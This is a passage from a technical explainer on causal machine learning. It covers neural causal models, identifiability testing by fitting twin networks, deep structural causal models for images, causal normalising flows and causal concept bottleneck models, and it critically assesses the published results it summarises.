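F is the same function as before. Age, body mass index (BMI) and systolic blood pressure are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and diabetes is 1 or 0. For a patient with average values, the predicted risk is 13 per cent without diabetes and 24 per cent with it.

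A doctor can examine this formula term by term. For example, the age terms reach their lowest value about 1.6 standard deviations below the average age, so among the very youngest patients the predicted risk rises as age falls. This is probably a side effect of describing the curve with a parabola. Almodóvar and colleagues also calculate from the fitted curve that lowering blood pressure from 180 to 120 would reduce the log-odds of ischemia by 0.59, which cuts the odds by about 45 per cent. This estimate includes only the direct effect of blood pressure on ischemia, and it relies on a graph they took from earlier work and assumed to be correct.

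Removing the weak connections left the fit of this model unchanged, while replacing curves with formulas made it slightly worse. For continuous variables, the method also assumes that noise is additive. Almodóvar and colleagues tested this assumption on simulated data based on the protein network. They trained a classifier to tell data generated by the fitted model from the original data, so an accuracy of 50 per cent would mean it was only guessing. The classifier was right 54 per cent of the time when the noise was additive and 67 per cent when it was not. With non-additive noise, its accuracy was 55 per cent on data from a more flexible neural model whose mechanisms nobody can read.

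## Using neural networks as the mechanisms

A short formula can describe how blood pressure affects the risk of ischemia, but not how age affects a brain scan. For images, and for tables whose variables interact in ways modellers can't guess in advance, a neural network can be placed at each node of the causal graph. Each network takes a variable's direct causes and a background term as inputs and outputs a value for the variable. This makes the model more flexible. In a test by Almodóvar and colleagues, a neural model imitated data with non-additive noise better than their readable model did.

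A reader can still see the arrows and the effects of interventions. If the hospital's network for recovery has no input for a patient's postcode, changing the postcode can change the patient's predicted recovery only through another variable in the graph. The reader can also set treatment to 1 and see how every downstream variable changes. However, she cannot read the function at a node. With two yes-or-no causes she could tabulate it by trying all four combinations, but with ten continuous causes she can only sample a few points. The presence of an arrow is also less informative than its absence, because a network may learn to ignore an input.

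### The neural causal model

The *neural causal model* of Xia and colleagues is an SCM with two restrictions. Every mechanism is a feedforward network, in which information passes from inputs to output without loops, and every background term is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The second restriction doesn't limit what the model can represent, because a network can turn the number into a value with a different distribution. For example, a network that outputs 1 whenever the background term is below 0.3, and 0 otherwise, acts as a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time.

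The model represents hidden confounding with background terms that networks share. The modeller finds the largest groups of variables in which a two-headed arrow joins every pair, and gives each group one term, which is an input to the network of every variable in the group. If the hospital never recorded severity, treatment and recovery would share a term that stands in for it. Suppose a third variable, diet, had a hidden common cause with recovery but none with treatment. The model would then have two shared terms, and the recovery network would receive both. Treatment and diet would have no term in common, as the graph requires.

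Neural mechanisms can represent any SCM over variables with finitely many values. Xia and colleagues prove that, for any such SCM, some neural model with the same arrows and shared noise terms matches the effects of every intervention. But training on observational data does not in general determine what the model predicts about interventions.

They illustrate both results with a hypothetical study of diet and blood pressure. Of every 256 people, 144 eat a lot of vegetables, and 54 of those have high blood pressure. Of the other 112, 78 have high blood pressure. Xia and colleagues write down four networks that reproduce these figures exactly. The table also includes the true model, which the analyst would not have.

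| Model | High blood pressure if everyone ate the diet | If nobody did | Effect of the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet affects blood pressure, no hidden common cause | 0.375 | 0.696 | −0.32 |
| Blood pressure affects diet | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0 |
| Hidden common cause, first column as high as possible | 0.648 | 0.305 | +0.34 |
| Hidden common cause, first column as low as possible | 0.211 | 0.305 | −0.09 |
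| True model | 0.469 | 0.656 | −0.19 |

A doctor who knows that diet affects blood pressure, and not the reverse, can rule out the second network. The other three all fit her causal graph, which has an arrow from diet to blood pressure and a hidden common cause of both, but they differ even on whether vegetables help.

Recording how much salt people eat determines the answer if diet affects blood pressure only through salt and the hidden common cause does not affect salt directly. This is the front-door graph again, and every network with this structure that fits the records must give 0.469. Xia and colleagues construct one that gives this correct answer although its functions differ from those of the true model. Even someone who could read the inside of each network would therefore learn little about how salt raises blood pressure.

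### Fitting the data twice

The same idea lets an analyst test identifiability by training models instead of using do-calculus. The analyst trains two copies of the model, with the same graph, to reproduce the data, one while maximizing the queried effect and the other while minimizing it. If both fit the data and still give the same effect, the effect is identifiable.

To push P(y | do(x)) up, training minimises

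−(average log-probability of the records) − λ × log P(y | do(x))

To lower P(y | do(x)), the last term uses 1 − P(y | do(x)) in its place. The weight λ falls from 1 to 0.001 during training, so the two copies move apart early on. Later, fitting the data brings them back together if the data allow only one answer. At the end, the analyst accepts the answer if the gap between the copies is below a threshold τ. Otherwise, the program reports failure.

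Without the salt records, the two copies should end up near 0.65 and 0.21, so the analyst gets no single answer. With the salt records, both should end up near 0.47. Xia and colleagues prove that if training is perfect and the observed distribution is known exactly, the test accepts the same effects that do-calculus can identify.

The ID algorithm gives the same answer about whether a query is identifiable, using only the graph and almost no computing time, so it is the better choice for a modeller who needs nothing more. The neural test also produces an estimate when the query is identifiable. When it is not, the two fitted values show roughly how far apart the possible answers lie.

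### What the simulations showed

Xia and colleagues tried the test on eight small graphs. The effect of X on Y is identifiable in four of them, including the back-door and front-door graphs. It is not identifiable in the other four, which include the "bow", which has only X, Y and a hidden common cause, and the instrument graph, in which a measured variable affects Y only through X.

For each graph, they generated 20 random SCMs and drew 10,000 rows of binary data from each. They trained each pair of networks for 3,000 passes and ran every trial four times on the same data. They compared the average effect, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)), and accepted an effect only if the average gap plus 1.65 standard errors was below a threshold, trying thresholds of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. The experiments took about 150 hours on GPUs.

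On graphs where the effect is not identifiable, the gap grew quickly and stayed large. The test correctly classified these effects as non-identifiable nearly every time, with no mistakes on the bow or instrument graph. On identifiable graphs, the gap shrank slowly, so the test wrongly classified many effects as non-identifiable early in training but improved later. By the end, most of these gaps were below 0.03.

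The perfect score on the bow graph was easy to achieve, because the test only had to detect a gap above 0.05 and the possible effects on this graph always span a range of width 1. The hard cases are graphs and data for which the effect is unidentifiable but the range is narrow.

Finite data cause errors in both directions. Two networks can fit 10,000 rows about equally well and still differ slightly on an identifiable effect, so a strict threshold rejects correct answers. A loose threshold accepts effects that the data only narrow to a small range. That may be harmless if the range is too small to matter, but the program will report a single number as if the data had fixed it. Training can also get stuck before either network reaches its extreme. The two may then agree because the search was poor, and the analyst would accept an answer that the data do not support.

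The four repeated runs start from different random settings but use the same 10,000 rows, so they cannot show how much the gap would change with a new sample. Xia and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold τ from the gaps in preliminary runs, where they knew which effects were identifiable. An analyst with a new graph cannot be sure that the same threshold suits it. Xia and colleagues also concede that nobody fully understands how errors in fitting the data affect the answers about interventions.

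They tested the accuracy of the estimates separately on the four identifiable graphs, using 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows and running 25 trials at each size. For comparison, they trained a neural model without the causal structure and took its observed difference between X = 1 and X = 0 as the effect. Both models fitted the records better as the data grew. The comparison model got the effect wrong on three graphs at every data size, and got it right only on the graph where the observed and causal differences are the same. The causal model did about as well as a specialised statistical method that estimates the effect without modelling the rest of the system. In all these trials the networks had the correct graph.

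### Searching for an estimator instead of a proof

Identifiability in this sense is a yes-or-no property that assumes unlimited data, and even a far-fetched pair of models can force a "no". Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, propose a looser notion that depends on what a computer can find. The analyst chooses a prior distribution over SCMs, a class of estimators, an error tolerance ε and an acceptable failure rate δ. The effect counts as identifiable, relative to those choices, if the class contains an estimator for which

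P(|true effect − estimate| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

To search for one, Bynum and colleagues draw an SCM from the prior, simulate a small dataset from it and compute the true effect from the SCM's equations. They repeat this thousands of times and train a network to predict the effect from the dataset, much as developers build pretrained causal predictors. They then estimate the probability on the left as the share of new simulated cases in which the network's prediction is within ε of the true effect.

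Whether a question counts as identifiable can depend on the tolerance alone. In the diet example without salt, the records and the graph allow any value between 0.211 and 0.648 for the share of people who would have high blood pressure if everyone ate the diet. A guess of 0.43 is therefore off by at most 0.22. With a tolerance of 0.22, the question counts as identifiable, although do-calculus rightly gives no answer.

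The prior matters at least as much. Xia and colleagues treat the effect in the instrument graph as unidentifiable because they allow equations of any shape. For the same kind of graph, Bynum and colleagues drew only linear equations with coefficients from fixed ranges. Their network learned to estimate the effect, and more of its estimates fell within the tolerance as the datasets grew from 10 rows to 1,000. This result agrees with the formula for linear instruments, but the network learned its estimator without anyone deriving one. Learning estimators this way could be useful for combinations of data that no existing algorithm covers.

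One such combination mixes observational and experimental data when a hidden variable confounds the effect. Adding experimental data helped, especially when confounding was strong, but training only on experimental data worked worse than training only on observational data. The simulated experiments spread treatments evenly between −1 and 1, while the task was to predict the effect of raising everyone's usual treatment by 1. Without observational data, the network had no information about the usual treatment.

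A failed search is weak evidence that the data lack an answer, because the result also depends on the network's design and training. When estimating effects on single individuals from 100 rows, including simulated copies of some individuals under the opposite treatment, one network design explained 47 per cent of the variation in the true effects and another explained 89 per cent. Increasing the data to 1,000 rows made some estimates of individual effects substantially worse. More data cannot remove information, so the training or the design must have caused the decline.

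A successful search shows only that the estimator works on systems like those in the prior. If the analyst's prior contains little hidden confounding and the hospital has a lot, the estimated probability of success will be too high, and the analyst may not be able to detect the error from the hospital's records. Bynum and colleagues have so far tried the method only on graphs with a handful of variables. It seems most useful after the ID algorithm has shown that an effect is identifiable in principle, when an analyst wants to know whether 100 patients are enough to estimate it.

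### Deep structural causal models for images

In an earlier paper, *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) assumed no hidden common causes, which makes every intervention question identifiable. They focused instead on recovering the background terms of a single case. For a picture of a handwritten digit whose stroke thickness and brightness are variables in the graph, the background term covers everything else about the picture, such as which digit it is and its slant.

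Each variable has its own mechanism, which takes the variable's parents as inputs. The mechanisms for thickness and brightness are *normalising flows*, which are networks that can run backwards. Given a digit's thickness and brightness, the brightness flow returns the one value of the background term that could have produced that brightness.

Running a flow backwards on whole images takes a lot of computing, so the image mechanism has two parts. One network, the decoder, draws an average picture μ from the parents and a short code z. A second network, the encoder, estimates z from the real picture. This step is approximate. Whatever the decoder cannot draw remains as a difference for each pixel, which the model keeps. To change the parents, it computes

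new image = old image + μ(z, new parents) − μ(z, old parents)

A quirk in the pen stroke that the decoder would have blurred therefore survives.

Pawlowski and colleagues tested how a wrong graph affects a model's results. They simulated digits in which thicker strokes are also brighter, and fitted a model with each of three graphs. They then raised the thickness by 2 and compared each model's image with the true one, which they could compute because they had written the simulation. Brightness runs up to 255 in these images. In the last column, a number closer to zero means a better fit.

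| Arrows in the model | Average error per pixel after raising thickness | Fit to the observed data (lower bound on log-probability) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | −5,925 |
| Thickness → image, brightness → image | 31.8 | −5,527 |
| The same, and thickness → brightness | 17.6 | −5,693 |

If the graph has no arrows, the intervention doesn't change the image. If the arrow from thickness to brightness is missing, the strokes get thicker but not brighter. The full graph gives by far the smallest error.

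Pawlowski and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that the fit to observed data also improves consistently as the model gains structure. The full model scores 0.9 higher than the incomplete model on brightness but 167 lower on the images, although the image mechanisms in both models have the same inputs. The difference on the images probably comes from training rather than from the graph, and the scores are lower bounds that may not be equally tight. Still, choosing the graph with the best overall fit would have led an analyst to the wrong one.

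Pawlowski and colleagues also fitted a model to brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, with age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the brain's fluid-filled cavities as variables. Raising a person's age in the model shrank the brain in the generated scan and slightly enlarged the cavities, while the folds of the cortex stayed recognisably the same. The generated scans look plausible but can't be checked directly, because a person can't be scanned at two different ages at the same moment. They suggest using a second scan from a few years later as an approximate check.

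*Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) reviews the models that followed and also takes the graph as known. Pawlowski and colleagues also caution that flexible networks may leave the true mechanism undetermined even when the graph is right. In that case, whether a counterfactual has a unique answer depends on assumptions about the shape of the mechanisms.

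### One flow for all the variables

Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal Normalizing Flows*, use a single invertible network for the whole system. In one direction it computes the variables from the background terms, and in the other it computes a case's background terms from its recorded values. The modeller puts the variables in causal order and removes connections inside the network so that no variable depends on a later one or, if the full graph is known, on anything the graph rules out.

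To intervene on a variable, the method adjusts that variable's background term until the variable takes the required value, then recomputes everything downstream with the other background terms unchanged. It does this because the network has no separate mechanism to replace.

Exact inversion is possible only if different background values always produce different outcomes. This can hold for continuous variables such as blood pressure, but it fails for recovery in the hospital's SCM, where a severe patient who recovers with treatment could have had any U_R below 0.5.

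Exact inversion also does not show that the recovered background terms are the right ones. For example, when the two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.5, X and Y, both equal 1, a flow with the order X, Y recovers terms of 1 for X and 0.5 for Y, while a flow with the order Y, X recovers 0.5 for X and 1 for Y. Both flows invert exactly and fit the data equally well, but at most one recovers the right terms.

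| Design | How the graph enters | Recovering background terms | Hidden common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural causal model | One network per variable, with shared background terms | Usually only a range, because the variables are discrete | Allowed if the graph shows them |
| Deep SCM | One mechanism per variable | Exact for flows, approximate for images | Assumed absent |
| Causal normalising flow | The order of the variables and the connections inside one network | Exact for continuous variables | Assumed absent |

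A missed common cause does the most damage because it can't be detected from the model's fit. If the hospital had recorded only treatment and recovery, a deep SCM with an arrow from treatment to recovery would estimate that treatment lowers the chance of recovery by 0.12, when treatment actually raises it by 0.15. The two copies of a neural causal model with the same single arrow would both give −0.12. Someone would have to think of severity and draw the two-headed arrow for the test to show that the data can't determine the effect.

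## Arranging the concepts in images and text as a causal graph

In Pawlowski and colleagues' model of brain scans, the image is the final effect, and the analyst already knows the person's age and sex. Many predictors have to work in the other direction, from an image or text to a diagnosis or decision. Single pixels and words make poor causal variables, so researchers instead connect concepts in the graph, such as "smoker" or "bronchitis", which a network first predicts from the raw input. The design does not exclude text, but most experiments so far use images and tables.

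### The flat concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. An encoder network predicts each concept V from the raw input X, and a simpler predictor, often a linear one, computes the output Y:

P(Y, V | X) = P(Y | V) × P(V | X)

This requires training examples with labels for the concepts as well as for the output, but it lets a person correct the model while using it. If the encoder gives "fluid in the lungs" a probability of 0.1 and a radiologist can see the fluid, she can set the concept to 1, and the model recomputes its diagnosis. Researchers call this a *ground-truth intervention*. It corrects the model's error about the patient, whereas an ordinary intervention is used to predict what would happen if the patient changed.

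The standard model is flat, with arrows only from the concepts to the output. Suppose it computes the log-odds of lung cancer as

−4 + 2 × smoker + 1.5 × cough

The model gives a smoker with a cough a 38 per cent risk of cancer. If the user sets "cough" to 0, the risk falls to 12 per cent, which wrongly implies that cough medicine prevents cancer. The weight of 1.5 on "cough" is reasonable for predicting cancer, but not for estimating the effect of treating the cough.

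Another problem is that the model has no arrows between concepts, so changing one concept does not change the others. Setting "smoker" to 0 leaves "cough" at 1, although people who have never smoked cough less. If a doctor corrects "smoker" from no to yes, the model does not revise a mistaken prediction for "bronchitis".

### Learning a graph along with the predictor

The *Causal Concept Graph Model* of Dominici and colleagues lets concepts depend on each other without anyone having to specify how. If every concept could depend on every other one, the model would contain loops. For example, it might need "lipstick" to predict "makeup" and "makeup" to predict "lipstick". To avoid loops, the model has two layers that contain the same concepts.

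1. From the raw input, the encoder computes two vectors for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present. These estimates form the first layer, the copies.
2. Each copy passes on a blend of its two vectors, p × (presence vector) + (1 − p) × (absence vector).
3. The second layer predicts each concept again, this time from the copies of all the *other* concepts. A learned weight for each possible arrow determines how much each copy contributes.

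All arrows run from the first layer to the second, so there are no loops during training, whatever the weights are. To get a graph that also works without the copies, training adds a penalty for loops,

Tr((I + (β/k) A∘A)^k) − k

where k is the number of concepts, A is the matrix of weights, A∘A squares each of its entries and β is a scaling constant. Like the NOTEARS constraint, this equals zero only if the graph has no loops. The model also sets weights below a learned threshold to zero, which keeps the graph sparse.

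While training the second layer, Dominici and colleagues replace the copies' predicted values with the true labels. Each training example works like a do-operation because the values come from outside instead of from the encoder. This prepares the model for users who will set concepts by hand.

At test time, the model no longer needs the second set of concepts and can *unfold* into an ordinary causal graph. It predicts the concepts without parents from the raw input, then computes their children, and continues until it reaches the output. If the graph still contains a loop after training, the program deletes the weakest arrow in the loop.

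For example, on Checkmark, a small synthetic dataset with four concepts, the model learned the rules "C is the opposite of B" and "D holds if A and C hold". When unfolded, the model predicts A and B from the input, computes C from B, and then D from A and C. If a user sets B to "yes", C becomes "no" and so does D. If the user also sets C to "yes", the intervention cuts the arrow from B to C, and B can no longer affect D. Dominici and colleagues call this *blocking*.

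The model was compared with an opaque network and a flat bottleneck on four datasets. The table gives accuracy over all concepts and the output together.

| Dataset | Opaque network | Flat bottleneck | Model with learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmark (synthetic table) | 90.2% | 90.3% | 88.2% |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| CelebA (faces) | 79.6% | 79.0% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 94.9% | 92.2% | 93.3% |

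Dominici and colleagues describe performance as competitive when it is, for example, within one percentage point of existing models. On three of the four datasets, their model trailed the opaque network by 1.3 to 1.9 points, which is more than one point but still small.

Corrections were more effective than in the flat models. On the face dataset, the researchers first distorted the inputs so that the models made more mistakes, then corrected concepts a few at a time. After seven corrections, accuracy on the remaining labels rose by about 15 percentage points. The flat models needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain, because correcting a concept in a flat model can affect only the output.

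Blocking removed the whole effect of one concept on another in every dataset, while 98 to 100 per cent of it remained in the flat bottleneck. This follows from the model's structure, since one concept cannot affect another through a path that an intervention has cut. The effect before blocking was 34 percentage points on dSprites but only 0.04 points on the face dataset with the learned graph, so there was almost nothing to remove in the second case.

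### Different graphs from the same pictures

The dSprites pictures show why a working graph need not be a true one. The rules behind the pictures make a heart large if it is on the right and red if it is at the top. The label is "yes" for shapes that are both large and red. Shape and position therefore affect size and colour. The model instead learned the chain

size → shape → colour

with no arrows to or from position. It found the correct rule for the label, and its overall accuracy was 99.44 per cent, compared with 99.40 per cent for a version that used the correct graph. But if a user makes the object large in the learned model, its predicted shape may change. In the process that produced the pictures, size has no effect on shape.

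On the face dataset, the model with the learned graph predicts "wearing lipstick" from "attractive". Dominici and colleagues also trained a version with a graph from a discovery algorithm. This version predicts "attractive" from "wearing lipstick". Setting "wearing lipstick" to yes for a person in a photograph can switch "attractive" from no to yes in the second model, but leaves it unchanged in the first. Each result correctly describes its model, but neither is evidence about the effect of wearing lipstick.

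Dominici and colleagues state that their model can learn different graphs from the same data, and that no single graph is correct for a model's reasoning. They see this as an advantage because a developer can train several models, inspect their graphs and keep one that passes a fairness check.

### Building the graph from data and documents

De Felice and colleagues aim for a graph that matches the world. They call their model C²BM, short for "causally reliable concept bottleneck model", and build it in these stages:

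1. If the data have no concept labels, a language model suggests concepts and a vision-language model labels each image by how well it matches each concept's name. The researchers did this for X-rays of patients with suspected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung.
2. GES searches the labelled data and returns a graph in which some links have no direction.
3. For each undirected link, the language model GPT-4o gets passages from relevant documents and chooses one direction, the other, or no causal link. It answers ten times, and the most frequent answer decides.
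4. An encoder turns the raw input into one vector per concept, which takes the place of the background term.
5. A second network turns each concept's vector into weights for that concept's parents.

Each concept with parents is then a weighted sum of them. In the *Asia* network of lung disease, for example, the equation for dyspnoea (shortness of breath) is

dyspnoea = σ(θ₁ × bronchitis + θ₂ × either)

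where "either" means tuberculosis or lung cancer, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ therefore differ from patient to patient.

Five of the nine test datasets came from published networks with known graphs. These networks have no images, so De Felice and colleagues drew 10,000 cases from each, compressed the values with a neural network and mixed the result with noise to create an input. The table gives the number of wrong arrows in each graph and the accuracy on one chosen output.

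| Network | True arrows | Wrong in flat graph | Wrong after GES | Wrong after language model | Accuracy, opaque network | Accuracy, C²BM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 71.0% | 71.4% |
| Sachs | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 | 66.8% | 66.4% |
| Alarm | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 | 72.0% | 74.1% |

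On the image datasets, C²BM's accuracy ranged from 2.2 points below the opaque network's (birds) to 2.9 points above it (coloured digits). Using concepts and a graph therefore reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all.

GES accounted for most of the improvement over the flat graph. The language model made a large difference only on *Sachs*, the network of protein signals in cells, where it reduced the number of wrong arrows from 17 to 7. The researchers could not rely on a web search for this network, so they supplied documents themselves, apparently including the paper that first published the network. Without any documents, the language model left 12 wrong arrows, so half of the improvement came from the supplied text. The result therefore gives little evidence of how the method would do on a question that nobody has answered in print, although consulting the literature is a sensible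 way to build a graph.

A stronger language model also helped on *Sachs*. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o left an average of 8.5 wrong arrows and GPT-5 left an average of 3. Neither model improved the results on *Hailfinder*, a network for forecasting hail. The amount of data also mattered. With 100 cases instead of 10,000, the method made 56 errors on *Hailfinder* and 15 on *Sachs*.

### Coloured digits and a biased hiring manager

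De Felice and colleagues then tested whether a better graph protects a model from misleading correlations. They coloured handwritten digits so that every odd digit in the training data was green and every even digit was red or blue. They reversed the colours in the test data. GES linked colour to parity, and the language model removed the link.

All the models, including C²BM, still failed on the test data. The graph applies only after the encoder has predicted the concepts, and the encoder had learned to rely on colour when identifying digits. When someone corrected the digit by hand, C²BM improved more than any other model, classifying about 90 per cent of the images correctly as odd or even. Since the digit determines the answer, the remaining errors probably came from the weights, which the model still computed from the misleading image.

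The hiring test used the face dataset and an invented scenario. A manager counts applicants as "qualified" if they are attractive or wear both heavy makeup and lipstick. The manager then hires qualified applicants who have a pointy nose, which the role requires. The researchers measured how much the predicted chance of being hired changed when they switched "attractive" from no to yes. They then blocked the path from "attractive" to being hired by fixing "qualified" at one value for everyone.

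In C²BM, blocking cut the effect of attractiveness to 0.0 per cent. In the flat model with a linear last step, blocking raised the effect from 12.3 to 21.9 per cent, because "attractive" has its own arrow to the output. The zero again follows from the model's structure, but it is useful because a company could show that a named variable has no route to the decision.

However, fixing "qualified" removes everything the variable contributes. This did no harm in the test because the manager's idea of a qualification consisted only of bias, but in a real company it would also include skills. The test also changed the concept "attractive" rather than the photograph. The weights on "qualified" and "pointy nose" come from the image, so an applicant's looks could still influence the decision through those weights.

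### Why accuracy cannot confirm the graph

C²BM can be accurate with any graph. De Felice and colleagues prove that it can approximate any function of the input, whichever arrows it has. Take a concept with a single parent:

concept = θ(input) × parent

The second network can produce any value for the concept by setting θ to that value divided by the parent's value. If there are several parents, it can set all but one of the weights to zero. The network can therefore produce the concept's value just as well from an irrelevant concept as from a true cause.

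Their experiments agree with the proof. They changed between 5 and 100 per cent of the arrows in the five networks by reversing, adding or removing them at random. Accuracy with every arrow changed was at most 1.6 points lower than with 5 per cent changed. De Felice and colleagues present this as robustness, which it is for someone who needs only the prediction, but it also means that good accuracy provides almost no evidence that the graph is correct. The number of wrong arrows does provide such evidence, but counting them requires already knowing the right ones.

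The weights need similar caution, because each one applies only to a particular input. De Felice and colleagues give the example of a patient in the *Asia* data for whom the model predicts lung cancer with near certainty. The weight from bronchitis raises the chance of dyspnoea, but a stronger negative weight from "tuberculosis or cancer" outweighs it, so the model predicts that the patient is not short of breath. Read as a general law, the negative weight would mean that lung disease helps people breathe, whereas in the *Asia* network it makes dyspnoea more likely.

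Interventions can also give wrong results, because the weights depend on the raw input and not on the current values of the concepts. De Felice and colleagues use the relationship V₂ = e^V₁ to show how changing weights can imitate a curve. Multiplying V₁ by a weight of 2.72 gives the right answer when V₁ is 1, and the right weight when V₁ is 2 is 3.69. But if a user takes the first case and sets V₁ to 2, the weight stays at 2.72 and the model gives 5.44 instead of 7.39. De Felice and colleagues claim that their approximation and the graph together are enough for reliable interventions, but that holds only if the weight for a case remains right after the change.

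### How information leaks past the concepts

A concept's representation can carry more information than its name suggests. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies this *leakage* with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of clothes, shoes and bags. One version has eight concepts: the broad categories "clothes" and "goods", and six narrower groups such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so the concepts can't distinguish them.

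The ten kinds are equally common, so someone who knew only the true concepts could be right at most 60 per cent of the time, by naming one kind for each of the six groups. A flat bottleneck scored 91.2 per cent.

The extra accuracy must come from something other than the concepts' meaning. For example, the encoder might give "tops" a probability of 0.99 for T-shirts and 0.95 for pullovers. A reader takes both numbers to mean "this is a top", but the last stage can learn to use the difference to tell the garments apart. It could also use the small probability of "shoes" in a picture that contains no shoes. When Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected the concepts by hand, they overwrote these signals, and the flat model's accuracy fell to about 60 per cent.

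Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage as the accuracy above that ceiling:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

The flat bottleneck's leakage is therefore about 31 percentage points. This measure can prove that a model leaks but can't rule out leakage. In another version of the dataset, the researchers added concepts for the seasons so that the true concepts determine every class. The ceiling is then 100 per cent, so Λ is zero for every model, however much information it leaks.

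Both graph-based models also let information bypass the concepts. When De Felice and colleagues kept only "smoker" as a concept for predicting dyspnoea in the *Asia* data, a flat linear bottleneck was 56.0 per cent accurate, while C²BM reached 70.8 per cent, close to the opaque network's 71.0. Dominici and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the relevant concepts from a synthetic dataset, and their model stayed about 85 per cent accurate. Both teams count this as a strength, since real datasets rarely have every relevant concept. But someone who reads "smoker → dyspnoea" as the reason for a prediction would not learn what information gave C²BM its advantage of about 15 points over the linear bottleneck.

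### Closing the leaks

One remedy is to pass on only a yes or a no for each concept, so that no extra information can be carried in the decimals. Two earlier designs that do this scored 52 and 58 per cent on the eight-concept clothing data, below the ceiling. Another remedy is to train the two stages separately, so that the encoder is not rewarded for passing hidden information to the last stage.

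Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict which concepts each part of the model can use. In their *concept reasoning model* (CREAM), the modeller draws a graph of the permitted connections, and the program removes all others from the network. The output "T-shirt", for example, receives input only from the concept "tops". The modeller can also declare concepts mutually exclusive, which forces their probabilities to add to 1. The graph may contain two-way links between concepts that merely correlate, and Kalampalikis and colleagues state that they do not aim for causal consistency.

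They switched these restrictions on and off to see which ones prevented leakage on the clothing data.

| Restrictions in force | Accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Connections among concepts | 90.3% | 30.3 points |
| Connections among concepts, and exclusive groups | 67.6% | 7.6 points |
| Connections from concepts to outputs | 57.3% | 0 |
| All three | 57.1% | 0 |

Limiting the inputs of each output was enough to eliminate measurable leakage. Leakage remained when only the concepts themselves were organised, which is the part of the graph the other two models concentrate on. This result is experimental and isn't guaranteed, because even a single probability for "tops" could in principle encode three garments.

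An accuracy of 57 per cent reflects what the model can predict from the concepts alone, but it is not very useful. CREAM can therefore add a *side-channel*, a separate path that takes information from the image to the output without going through the concepts. This raised accuracy to 92.4 per cent, close to the opaque network's 92.7. The model still uses information that no concept describes, but the developer knows which path it takes and can measure it.

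To stop the side-channel from taking over, training switches it off at random, so the model has to learn to manage without it. Kalampalikis and colleagues then measure how much the model relies on each path. Let φ_c be the average improvement in prediction from adding the concepts, once when the side-channel is absent and once when it is present. Let φ_y be the same average for the side-channel. The *concept channel importance* is

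CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_y)

Suppose a model's predictive score is 0 with neither path, 50 with the concepts, 30 with the side-channel and 60 with both. Adding the concepts improves the score by 50 without the side-channel and by 30 with it, an average of 40. Adding the side-channel improves the score by 30 without the concepts and by 10 with them, an average of 20. The CCI is 40/60, or about 0.67.

Kalampalikis and colleagues require a CCI above 0.5. In their experiments, switching off the side-channel more often raised the CCI, and models with a higher CCI gained more from corrections. But a single CCI for the whole model can hide large differences between cases. The model hardly needs the side-channel for trousers and dresses, because the concepts identify them. For T-shirts and shirts, the side-channel determines which of the two the model picks, and the concepts don't explain that choice.

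Kalampalikis and colleagues also tested the two graph-based models on predicting from a face whether the person is smiling. C²BM barely improved until it had received more than five corrections, whereas De Felice and colleagues had found that it needed fewer corrections than other models. The two teams used different concepts and outputs. De Felice and colleagues also averaged the accuracy over all the concepts downstream of a correction, while Kalampalikis and colleagues looked only at the output. A graph may therefore help more to repair other concepts than to improve the final answer.

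### Explaining another model with a concept graph

DiConStruct (Moreira et al., 2024) uses a causal graph of concepts to explain an existing opaque model. It trains a second model to imitate the opaque model's predictions, and the second model's graph serves as the explanation. A bank could add it to its fraud detector without changing any of the detector's decisions.

Rudin's warning about substitute models applies here because the graph is part of the substitute. If the two models give different results for a customer, the graph explains a decision that the bank did not make. De Felice and colleagues add that DiConStruct relies only on observational data and uses no background knowledge.

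Dominici and colleagues argue that models with a built-in graph avoid this problem because the graph is part of the computation. That is true of the steps from one concept to the next, but in their model and in C²BM, the result also depends on vectors that the encoder passes along with the concepts, which a reader cannot interpret. Setting a concept by hand shows exactly how the output responds, but not how the network recognised the concept in the picture or what else it took from the picture.

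## Computing what would have happened in a single case

When a doctor sets "smoker" to 0 for one of her patients, she usually wants to know about that patient, not the average non-smoker. A bank customer may ask what her credit score would have been with a higher income. The answer should hold fixed everything about her that her income does not affect, including things nobody recorded. An SCM represents these unrecorded factors with its background terms, so the calculation has to infer the values of those terms from what actually happened.

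### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps:

1. *Abduction* works out the case's background terms from its recorded values.
2. *Action* intervenes to set the variable to its new value.
3. *Prediction* recomputes everything downstream from the new value and the recovered background terms.

In the bank's model, savings are M = 0.5X + U_M and the score is Y = 0.7M + 0.4X + U_Y, where X is income. Suppose a customer has an income of 1, savings of 1.5 and a score of 2. Abduction solves the two equations for her background terms:

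U_M = 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1

U_Y = 2 − 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.55

She saves 1 more than her income alone would suggest, and her score is 0.55 higher than her income and savings would suggest. Action then sets her income to 2, and prediction gives

M = 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2

Y = 0.7 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.55 = 2.75

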